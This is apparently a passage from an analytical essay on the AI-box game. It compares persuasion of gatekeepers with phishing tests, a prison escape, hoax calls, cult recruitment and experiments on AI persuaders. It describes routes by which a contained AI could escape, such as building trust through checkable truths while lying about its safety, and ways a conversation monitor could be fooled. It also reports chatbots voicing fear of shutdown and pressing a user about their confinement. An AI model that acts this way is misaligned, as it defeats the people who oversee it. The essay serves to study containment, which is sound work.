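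Training has done little to stop people from clicking phishing links. When people clicked a link in a test email, Ho and colleagues showed a control group a plain error page and gave four other groups different kinds of lesson. The trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average, perhaps partly because more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which reports a 15-month test on more than 14,000 employees of one company, found that such lessons didn't help and could even make people more susceptible.

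*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% drop in susceptibility within six to eight months, although at least 35.5% of employees still fell for a message at some point. But click rates can also drop because later messages are easier to spot or because people are away. During one dip in the study, about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week. The two less encouraging studies deserve more weight because both compared trained employees with untrained ones.

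### Telephone calls

Deception by telephone is more like the AI-box game than deception by email, because a caller can respond to what the other person says. In three tests reported in the Journal of Accountancy, US Treasury inspectors posed as the computer help desk of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, and asked employees to change their passwords to ones the callers suggested. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) describes a similar test at a bank, in which callers tried to get the staff's own online banking details. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had callers ask 48 employees to install software from an untrusted website. They had warned some of the employees about such calls a week earlier.

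| Test | People called | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IRS, 2001 | Not stated | 71% changed their password |
| IRS, 2004 | 100 | 35% changed their password |
| IRS, 2007 | 102 | 60% changed their password |
| Bank | 50 | 32% gave username and password, 16% the username only |
| Software request, no warning | Part of the 48 | 46% followed the instructions |
| Software request, warned a week earlier | Part of the 48 | 9% followed the instructions |

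These rates are far higher than the 3% who gave their login details by email. The requests and the workplaces differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the live voice alone. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) found the opposite, with a success rate of 6.6% for telephone approaches and 48.3% for email. Its participants answered yes or no to test scenarios, and most of those who refused the telephone approaches said they distrusted them. People may find it easier to be suspicious in a study than when a supposed colleague is waiting for an answer.

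The improvement at the IRS between 2001 and 2004 didn't last. The rise from 35% to 60% is too large to be chance, and CBS News' *Official* quotes the 2007 audit's finding that the agency's corrective actions "have not been effective".

A recent, specific warning seems to help much more than general training. The 9% figure may represent as few as one person, but other research supports the direction of the effect. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an experiment with an automated caller, found that people gave away less when the researchers told them more explicitly to protect information, though some still gave it away. The benefit of a warning also fades. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of research on these attacks, concludes that awareness training works only briefly and that repeating the same message doesn't help.

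A gatekeeper in the AI-box game is more like a warned employee than an unwarned one, and has been reminded of the danger minutes before the conversation starts. The IRS employees who changed their passwords thought they were helping their computer department. They had not decided to let an intruder in, so what they did would not count as a release in the game.

### The escape from Clinton

Prison staff know that the people around them may want to escape. State officials claimed that before 2015 nobody had escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*. On the night of 5 June that year, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, got out through a steam pipe and a manhole.

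Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the tailor shop where both men worked, had brought them hacksaw blades. Gene Palmer, an officer, had delivered tools from her, hidden in frozen meat. Virtanen (2016), in *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*, adds that Mitchell smuggled in a road atlas and called about rental cabins in Vermont. In a report quoted by WTSP, the state Inspector General blamed Mitchell's "willful, criminal conduct" and Palmer's "reckless actions". If that distinction is right, only Mitchell knowingly helped the two men escape.

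It is unclear how much persuasion she needed. Mitchell said that a fantasy of helping the prisoners had enticed her, and she admitted to sexual contact with Matt. But according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016), the official report describes her as flirting with both men, pursuing relationships with them and openly ignoring her supervisors. However, she backed out of meeting them outside with a vehicle and a gun as planned, so they fled on foot.

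Mitchell had no key that would have let the men out, so the escape also depended on other people neglecting their work. Officers at the front gate didn't search her bags. A search of Matt's cell in March missed a hole of about 18 by 14 inches in the rear wall. Sweat worked in the tunnels under the prison for 85 days, during which officers should have made more than 400 checks. The Inspector General concluded that if they had done a single one properly while he was out of his cell, "the escape would have been instantly foiled".

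If each of 400 checks had an independent 1% chance of being done properly, the officers would still have had a 98% chance of catching him (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). The failures were therefore almost certainly connected. The Inspector General blamed a "culture of complacency", which would affect every officer at once. The prisoners also exploited differences between officers by choosing a night when the man on duty was one who skipped the late checks.

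### What a prison adds to one person's will

Most prisoners have years to plead with, flatter or threaten the staff, and the great majority never get out that way. Nobody seems to record the failed attempts, so there is no rate to compare with the telephone tests. But gatekeepers released the AI in more than 40% of the recorded box games, and no prison could operate with a failure rate near that.

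Part of the difference is that an officer has no authority to free a prisoner. Even an officer who is convinced that a prisoner is innocent would have to commit a crime to release him. A gatekeeper in the box game does have the authority to release the AI, so the AI only has to convince the gatekeeper.

Colleagues make it harder for a gatekeeper to act on a private change of mind. On the Eclipse Phase forum, Byzantine Laser pointed out that a sympathetic guard would still have to get the prisoner past another guard at the front door, who is likely to care much less about that prisoner. The first guard can foresee this and so is less likely to try.

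One alert employee can also protect many others by reporting an attack. In the 15-month company study, Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly without creating too much work. At the IRS in 2007, however, only eight of the 102 employees reported the call, so most of those who refused did nothing to protect the next person.

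Sanctions give people a reason to refuse even when they have lost the argument. A guard who comes to believe that a prisoner deserves to be free still has a lot to lose by helping the prisoner escape. After the Clinton escape, Mitchell received two years and four months to seven years in prison, and Palmer received six months in jail. Russell lost only $10 when he released the AI.

Several of these protections had decayed at Clinton. Officials were investigating the relationship between Mitchell and Sweat as early as February 2015, four months before the escape, but failed to interview relevant witnesses. BTPM (2018) reports that the Inspector General found another improper relationship between a prisoner and a civilian worker there in 2017, two years after the escape. If an AI project relied on a similar system, a long quiet period might weaken it without anyone noticing, even if the AI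 did nothing to cause this.

### The hoax calls to restaurants

Between 1994 and 2004, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers at American fast-food restaurants to strip-search their employees. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals' *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009). He also targeted Taco Bell, Burger King and Applebee's, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Strip-search hoax creates headaches for restaurants* (April 2004).

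That month he called the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that he was investigating a theft. Summers searched Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee, took away her clothes and kept her in the office. The ordeal lasted more than three hours. The caller had Summers bring in her fiancé, Walter Nix, who sexually assaulted Ogborn on the caller's instructions. Nix went to prison. Summers lost her job and accepted a misdemeanour conviction. A jury acquitted the man police suspected of making the call.

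Two of the people the caller spoke to that evening refused, although the case is often cited as proof that people will do almost anything a confident caller tells them to. Jason Bradley, a cook, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable, then went back to work without doing anything to stop it. Later Summers handed the telephone to Tom Simms, a maintenance worker, who concluded with several other employees that the call was a fraud, which ended the incident. The caller needed a new helper several times, and each time he risked that the new person would see through him.

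The court record does not count the failed calls. Overlawyered, a blog about litigation, says the man would call dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him. If each of thirty successes took 24 calls, he failed about 690 times and succeeded about 4% of the time. The 24 is a guess, but his true success rate was probably much lower than the list of victims suggests.

People disagree about whether a warning would have protected the restaurants. The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that the evidence supported a finding that proper training or warning would have prevented further hoaxes, and that McDonald's had consciously decided not to provide it. McDonald's says in ABC News' *McDonald's Response* that it had given managers guidance on such calls several times before 2004, and that its manual forbids any search of an employee. If the company is right, its guidance either never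 reached Summers or failed to stop her. A warning helps only if the person connects it with the call they are on. According to a police report from Davenport, Iowa, an assistant manager at an Applebee's searched a waitress for 90 minutes in 2003 despite having recently read a company memo about hoax calls.

The experts in the Ogborn case agreed the managers had followed a strong human instinct to obey apparent authority. McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police. Summers therefore thought it was her duty to obey, whereas a gatekeeper's duty is to refuse. A boxed AI would begin with no authority over its keeper, though it might gain some if the keeper came to rely on its advice.

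### Recruitment to the Unification Church

The Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, had a reputation for brainwashing recruits. In *The making of a moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker examined whether people joined by choice or were brainwashed. Much of the suspicion concerned two-day residential workshops, where members never left guests alone and showered them with attention.

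According to a 1984 review in The Spectator, 10% of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. The reviewer concluded that the methods "work a bit, but not very well".

Another summary, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, says that under 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were still full-time members after a year. This is compatible with the first account but much less precise about how many joined. It adds that of everyone who visited one of the movement's centres at least once, fewer than one in 200 remained after two years. If 4% of workshop guests stayed that long, at most one visitor in eight can have attended a workshop, so most people dropped out before the recruiters could use their strongest methods.

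These figures are hard to reconcile with a technique that overpowers anyone exposed to it. The guests were willing, spent two days surrounded by believers and hadn't vowed to refuse, yet nine out of ten didn't join. Whether a guest joined must have depended largely on who they were and what they wanted.

But the figures don't prove that those who joined could have resisted. A method of persuasion might be very hard for a few people to resist, just as a drug that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to the few who are allergic to it. Barker's figures show that such people were at most a small minority of the guests. That is more reassuring for a project with a single, well-chosen gatekeeper than for one whose AI could speak to thousands of people, any of whom could release it.

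Joining a religious movement is also a far greater commitment than letting an AI out of a box. A recruit gives up a career and perhaps a family, and has to keep choosing to stay. The 10% who joined for more than a week may be a better comparison than the 4% who stayed, because a gatekeeper who gives in once has released the AI, even if they regret it a week later.

### Why famous successes overstate the rate

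Selective reporting distorts the record of these cases, as it does the record of box games. A manager who hangs up on a hoax caller has no reason to sue, and an inspector general has no reason to write a 150-page report about an officer who refused a prisoner's request. Barker avoided this problem by counting the guests who went home as well as those who joined.

Persistence makes the distortion worse. After incidents at four Boston-area restaurants in one month, a Wendy's spokesman said the hoax caller could be "very convincing and persuasive". He may well have been, but a caller of modest ability would have fooled a similar number of restaurants if he had tried enough of them. To judge the caller's skill, we would need to hear the calls where people hung up.

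Failed attempts can be unrepresentative too, so a low average success rate can't show that a particular gatekeeper is safe. The hospital employees who ignored the password email might have clicked on the one about vacation policy. A persuader who can learn what works on each person should do better than the average, and one who gets only a single attempt may do worse.

### How close these cases come to the game

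In the real cases, as in the box game, one person has authority or access and another has a motive to make them misuse it. These cases also weaken the objection that gatekeepers give in only because nothing real is at stake. Summers lost her job and Mitchell went to prison, and neither stood to gain anything like a cure for cancer.

But the persuaders in these cases had advantages that an AI party lacks. Summers and the IRS employees didn't know that anyone was trying to deceive them, and the workshop guests had come to listen. Mitchell knew that Matt and Sweat were dangerous prisoners, but they saw her in person at work and had months to win her over. An AI party has about two hours, and can use only text, to persuade someone who has announced that they will refuse. None of these cases shows that anyone could succeed under those conditions, so they can't confirm Yudkowsky's results.

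These cases are more informative about a real box, whose keepers might spend months with the AI, as Mitchell did with the two prisoners. The keepers would know from the first day that the AI might try to persuade them, but the officers at Clinton knew the same about their prisoners and still skipped the checks.

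## Controlled experiments with AI persuaders

The persuaders at Clinton, on the telephone and in the AI-box games were all human. Researchers have also tested how well real AI systems persuade people, usually by randomly assigning participants to an AI, a human persuader or a control group. Early systems did poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 test in which an automated debater couldn't match professionals. Systems from 2025 and 2026 do much better.

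### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with skilled humans. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI moved it.

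| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the others use the AI's average over three experiments.

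The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and half of them had held at least about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

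Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Switching sides is closer to a gatekeeper's change of mind than an average shift in opinion is, but the converts presumably include people who moved only from 45 to 55 and were never firmly opposed.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A project could try to use this fading by making a persuaded keeper wait, away from the AI, before acting. The follow-up can't show how long the wait should be, because nobody measured opinions after a day or a week.

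### The number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. It did about as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.7 to 1.6 points.

The researchers think the AI normally wins because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the AI at full speed and about 12 when it was slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped as well. Participants were bad at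 spotting false claims, and their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all of the results. Slowing the AI changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.5. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but only tied with the coached debaters. The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 claims to 37, so on the same logarithmic scale, the slowed AI should have led the debaters by between 3 and 4 points. The debaters apparently got more out of each claim than the AI did.

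An earlier analysis avoids the comparison between people and machines. In their 2025 work on the levers of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned AI models different persuasion instructions and found that the instructions that produced more claims also shifted opinion further. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the participants differed between instructions. But an instruction to use more facts may also change the tone or structure of a model's messages, so the result doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's opinions.

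### Donations and petitions

Because people can easily change their opinions on a questionnaire, the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

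Changing people's opinions and getting them to act may require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

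Telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue was the best approach for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting petition signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Letting it combine all the approaches produced a gain of 23.7 points. If releasing an AI is more like signing a petition than answering a survey, the number of claims the AI makes may affect a gatekeeper less than the debating results suggest.

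The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but gained signatures mostly among people who did. This is somewhat reassuring if the keeper firmly opposes release. It is less so if the keeper plans to release the AI once it seems safe, because that keeper already has some sympathy for the idea and only needs a reason to act.

### Manipulative cues

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI succeeds more often when it manipulates people. They used the company's own Gemini 3 Pro and recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements.

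The model always had a hidden goal. With some participants, it was instructed to pursue the goal using manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. With others, its instructions didn't mention such cues, and it was instructed not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards and didn't talk to an AI. The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched to the side the AI or the cards favoured.

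| Subject | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. With the instructions, it changed the minds of only three more people per hundred, a difference that could easily be chance. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of mind, while attacks on outsiders and doubts about other sources of information correlated with more. These correlations may not reflect the cues' effects, because a model might appeal to fear when the participant is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective.

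The health results complicate this, because there the instructions to manipulate made a clear difference, from 41% to 55%. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the cues caused the difference. They suggest that the model's safety training on medical subjects may have made it dull and repetitive, which could explain why, without those instructions, it did no better than the cards. The counts are also imprecise. Another AI model did the counting, and its accuracy against human labels was only 57% on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

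Results in one country predicted results in another poorly. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is also a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the AI-box record, since its players come mostly from a few English-speaking online communities.

The weak link between cues and success matters for anyone who plans to have a second person read a boxed AI's conversations. A reader looking for threats, flattery and guilt would have flagged many conversations that changed nobody's mind. They would also have missed many persuasive ones, because the model instructed not to deceive anyone was nearly as persuasive on policy and investment.

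### Advisers who prove unreliable

In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), 1,242 people took part in a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was right about half the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same job without pay. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

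Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. These percentages overstate the persuasion, because some people would have been wrong anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong, compared with 44.9% for those Claude tried to mislead. Claude's deception therefore raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points, and the human persuaders' deception raised it by about 8.

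In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was somewhat better at misleading people.

Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude's confident wording helped, since it used more words like "completely" and "totally" than people did. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern, but their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the human ones and were still much more persuasive, so confident wording can't be the general explanation.

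Claude's lead was about 13 points at the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. People seem to have noticed when it was wrong. Quiz takers complied with Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A keeper who catches an AI in one false claim might therefore become harder to persuade.

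That depends on the keeper finding out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, controlled how reliable the adviser was. In one of their four experiments, an AI argued for the right answer in four consecutive conversations, or for the wrong answer in all four. In a fifth conversation, it tried to talk the participant out of a correct answer they had been very confident in. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

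| Adviser's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the bad adviser still talked almost half of them out of a correct answer. This doesn't quite contradict the quiz results, because the quiz takers who lost trust in Claude had been sure enough of the answer to judge its advice themselves. A keeper could often check an AI's work on engineering or medicine, but might get conclusive feedback on the most important claim, that the AI is safe to release, only after releasing it.

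The pattern also suggests that an AI could win trust by being right about everything a keeper can check and lying only about the rest. In another experiment, GPT-5 got its way in 90% of final conversations after a perfect record and in 55% after a mixed one. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers, who got their way in 51% of final conversations with one and 45% with a mixed record.

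Confidence protected people somewhat, but far from completely. In the experiment with the table above, each extra 10 points of initial confidence cut the odds of being persuaded by about a quarter. In the experiment with GPT-5, participants began the final conversation about 90% confident on average, and the AI still persuaded 63% of those to whom it argued for the wrong answer. The researchers chose these puzzles, on physics, probability and similar subjects, partly because people often get them wrong. Someone who wants the right answer to a puzzle has no reason to stick to their first answer, whereas a gatekeeper has said that they will refuse whatever they hear.

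### Warned listeners and role-players

A gatekeeper also knows what the AI wants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) is the closest experimental equivalent. Before a political conversation with an AI, some of the 3,208 American participants read a short warning that someone can prompt such systems to persuade or manipulate, and that the systems may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Unwarned people moved by about 8 points on average, so warned people would still move by about 4.

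In the second of the two experiments, some participants also learned which way the AI would argue. This had no detectable additional effect, which is slight evidence against the idea that a gatekeeper is safe because they know the AI's goal. But the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

More active preparation seems to help as well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants acted out the training of a language model before meeting a persuasive AI, and their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than those of a control group. The result was barely statistically significant. Both findings are consistent with the telephone test, in which most recently warned employees refused to install the caller's software. None of these people had promised to refuse, and a promise might well strengthen the effect of a warning.

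Experiments by Moore and colleagues allow a rough comparison between role-players and people acting as themselves. In one experiment, participants chose among policy proposals according to values the researchers had assigned them, while in another, participants followed their own values.

| Participants' values | Persuaded by OpenAI's o3 | Persuaded by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned by the researchers | 58% | 35% |
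| Their own | 66% | 45% |

The role-players gave in slightly less often than the other group, when they should have given in more often if playing a part made people easy to persuade. This is weak evidence in favour of the AI-box game, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and kept fewer than half of the games. They excluded the rest mostly because a participant's first choice didn't match their values, which left only 78 games with o3 in the first experiment and 41 in the second.

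### From a shifted opinion to a release

These experiments count very different things as success, and none of them is much like opening a box.

| Outcome | What counts as success | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion rating | Any average movement along a 100-point scale | None |
| Changed side | Crossing the midpoint, even from 49 to 51 | None |
| Quiz answer | Choosing the answer the persuader wants | A small payment if it is wrong |
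| Petition | Signing with a real name and email address | A few minutes and some unwanted email |
| Donation | Giving more of a £1 bonus | At most £1 |
| Release in the game | Reversing a declared refusal | From nothing to thousands of dollars, and some pride |
| Release in life | Reversing a duty to refuse | Perhaps a career, and possibly far more |

An average shift of 13 points is hard to translate into a chance of release. If everyone moved 13 points, a gatekeeper who started at 0 would end at 13 and keep the AI in the box. If 13 people in 100 moved the whole length of the scale and the rest didn't move, that would imply a release in about one conversation in eight. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but a project with a single gatekeeper needs to know about the people who move furthest, and an average doesn't show how far they moved.

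Asking people for a rating twice may also encourage them to change it, since the repeated question is one of the cues Orne warned about. The control groups also answer twice, so comparing them with the persuaded groups removes much of this problem, but not all of it, because only the persuaded groups learn which way somebody wants their ratings to change. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please researchers wouldn't last for months. This is a good defence of the small effect that lasted, but not of the much larger one that disappeared.

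An AI might obtain release more easily than the short experiments suggest, since McFadzean talked for about four hours and a real keeper might talk to an AI for months. Release might also be harder to obtain, because participants in these studies were paid to sit through a conversation, and opinions hardly changed when Kalla tested covert chatbot arguments over eight weeks.

All of these studies are still far better experiments than the AI-box games, mainly because they have control groups. Liu and colleagues could subtract the quiz takers who would have been wrong anyway, but nobody knows how many gatekeepers would have released the AI out of curiosity if the AI party had said nothing persuasive. Preregistration and full samples also prevent the selective reporting that makes it impossible to pool the games' results.

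Access to the conversations varies more. Jones and colleagues released all of their transcripts with the names removed. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 examples, because the UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, doesn't share the rest with outsiders. The institute says that the conversations contain personal data and that anyone could use them, together with the measured results, to train more persuasive models. This is a better argument for secrecy than Yudkowsky's, and the researchers partly made up for the missing transcripts by publishing the measurements they took from them.

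The experiments lack a gatekeeper. Some participants had been warned and others were confident, but none had announced beforehand that they would refuse, and none stood to lose more than a few pounds or dollars. The AI also never argued for its own freedom. It asked participants to agree with it about a policy or to give to charity, and few people have a settled reason to refuse those requests.

The AI systems were also the ordinary models of their time, so the results can't show how persuasive a much more capable model would be. In 2002 a human had to play the AI in the AI-box game because no machine could converse well enough. Current models persuade better than champion debaters in short text conversations, so a real system could now play the part. A researcher could randomly assign committed gatekeepers to that system, a human player or a dull partner, and count the releases. If 1% of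 gatekeepers opened the box for the dull partner and 5% for the AI, about 280 gatekeepers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

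## Real episodes of people moved by AI systems

Outside experiments, people have risked a job for a chatbot, planned to rebuild one and campaigned to stop a company from retiring one. Some of these episodes look like real-life versions of the AI-box game.

An episode would be a natural version of the game if the person had something to release or protect, they had resolved not to give it up, the system pressed them to do so, and they gave way because of the conversation. None of the six episodes in the table meets all four conditions.

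| Episode | Something to release or protect | Resolved against it | System pressed for it | Gave way because of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer Blake Lemoine and the chatbot LaMDA, 2022 | Partly | No | Yes, by his account | Partly |
| A LessWrong user and a chatbot character, 2023 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| The campaign to keep OpenAI's model GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Yes, for OpenAI | Partly | No sign of it | No |
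| Delusions linked to chatbots | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Unclear |
| Chatbot personas that users spread, 2025 | Partly | No | Often | Unclear |
| A software maintainer and an AI agent under test, July 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, the maintainer refused |

The hardest condition to find in real episodes is a person who has firmly resolved to refuse. Few people expect a chatbot to make requests, so few decide in advance to turn them down.

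### The engineer and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory or hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that he noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood, and decided to press further. He came to believe it was a person. After executives dismissed his evidence, he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about Google's conduct. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and had fired him by the end of July 2022, according to *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022).

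Lemoine gave away some of the confidential information he had to protect, but he had no power to release LaMDA. Nothing suggests that he had ever resolved not to side with a chatbot.

Most of the evidence that LaMDA pressed Lemoine comes from Lemoine himself. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he denies having hired the lawyer himself. He says that LaMDA asked for a lawyer and chose to retain him after LaMDA and the lawyer talked at Lemoine's house. Lemoine also published a transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), but he and a colleague had joined several sessions together and edited some of their own prompts, though none of LaMDA's replies. In one exchange, LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off, but Lemoine had just asked what sorts of things it was afraid of, which assumed it had fears.

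LaMDA may have tended to agree with whoever was typing. When Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it didn't. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had responded as the robot she seemed to want. If he was right, the same tendency could explain why it presented itself to him as a person.

One exchange looks more like persuasion. Lemoine had long thought that Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells robots to protect themselves unless this conflicts with human orders or safety, amounted to building mechanical slaves. LaMDA asked him how a butler differs from a slave. He answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. Tiku reports that LaMDA changed Lemoine's mind about the law, and Lemoine said this answer led him "down the rabbit hole". The chatbot therefore argued him out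 of an opinion, but the opinion was about a fictional rule and he had no duty to defend it.

Lemoine's background probably mattered too. He was an ordained mystic Christian priest who had studied the occult, and he said he reached his conclusion as a priest before looking for experiments to prove it.

Unlike the other cases, this one includes a rough count of people who talked to the same system and reacted differently. Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). If "hundreds" means 300, one case is a rate of 0.3%, with an exact 95% confidence interval extending to about 1.8%. Google had an interest in making Lemoine look isolated, and his colleagues had presumably not spent months questioning LaMDA about whether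 it had a soul. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who dismissed Lemoine's claims, had written that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

### A character that asked about its confinement

In 2023 a software engineer described on LessWrong how a chatbot character had "hacked" their mind. The engineer had studied AI safety for a few years, considered advanced AI the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and thought Lemoine was out of his mind. Then, out of curiosity, they wrote a one-line prompt for a character called Charlotte, an artificial general intelligence that would act as the perfect girlfriend.

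Over several days of conversation, the engineer became attached to the character, Charlotte. It asked whether confining it for someone's entertainment was ethical, and returned to the question when the engineer changed the subject. The engineer eventually replied that they had no access to its code or to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to copy a model. The engineer then planned to recreate Charlotte by training a system with better memory on their saved conversations. They lost their attachment when they restarted the chat and the character boasted about manipulating people. The engineer later thought that they might have been unable to resist releasing a real superhuman AI.

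This episode is the closest of the six to the game in content. The character made much the same appeal that pinkgothic made to Tarwedge, but no human player wrote it. The engineer became attached despite knowing how such systems work and believing in the danger.

But the engineer had nothing to release and could only predict what they would have done with a real key. Tarwedge was too sure that he would refuse, and someone who has just come out of an embarrassing infatuation may make the opposite mistake. A general belief that AI is dangerous is also weaker than a decision to refuse a particular AI.

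The engineer shaped much of the character's behaviour by asking for an artificial general intelligence, and the character talked like the ones in films. One reader suggested that the engineer had willingly deceived themself for the experience, and the engineer replied that this was exactly right. They had also been depressed and had just left a relationship, although they warned readers not to make too much of that. Immersion seems the best explanation, as it did for Tarwedge, and loneliness seems to have made it easier.

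### The campaign for GPT-4o

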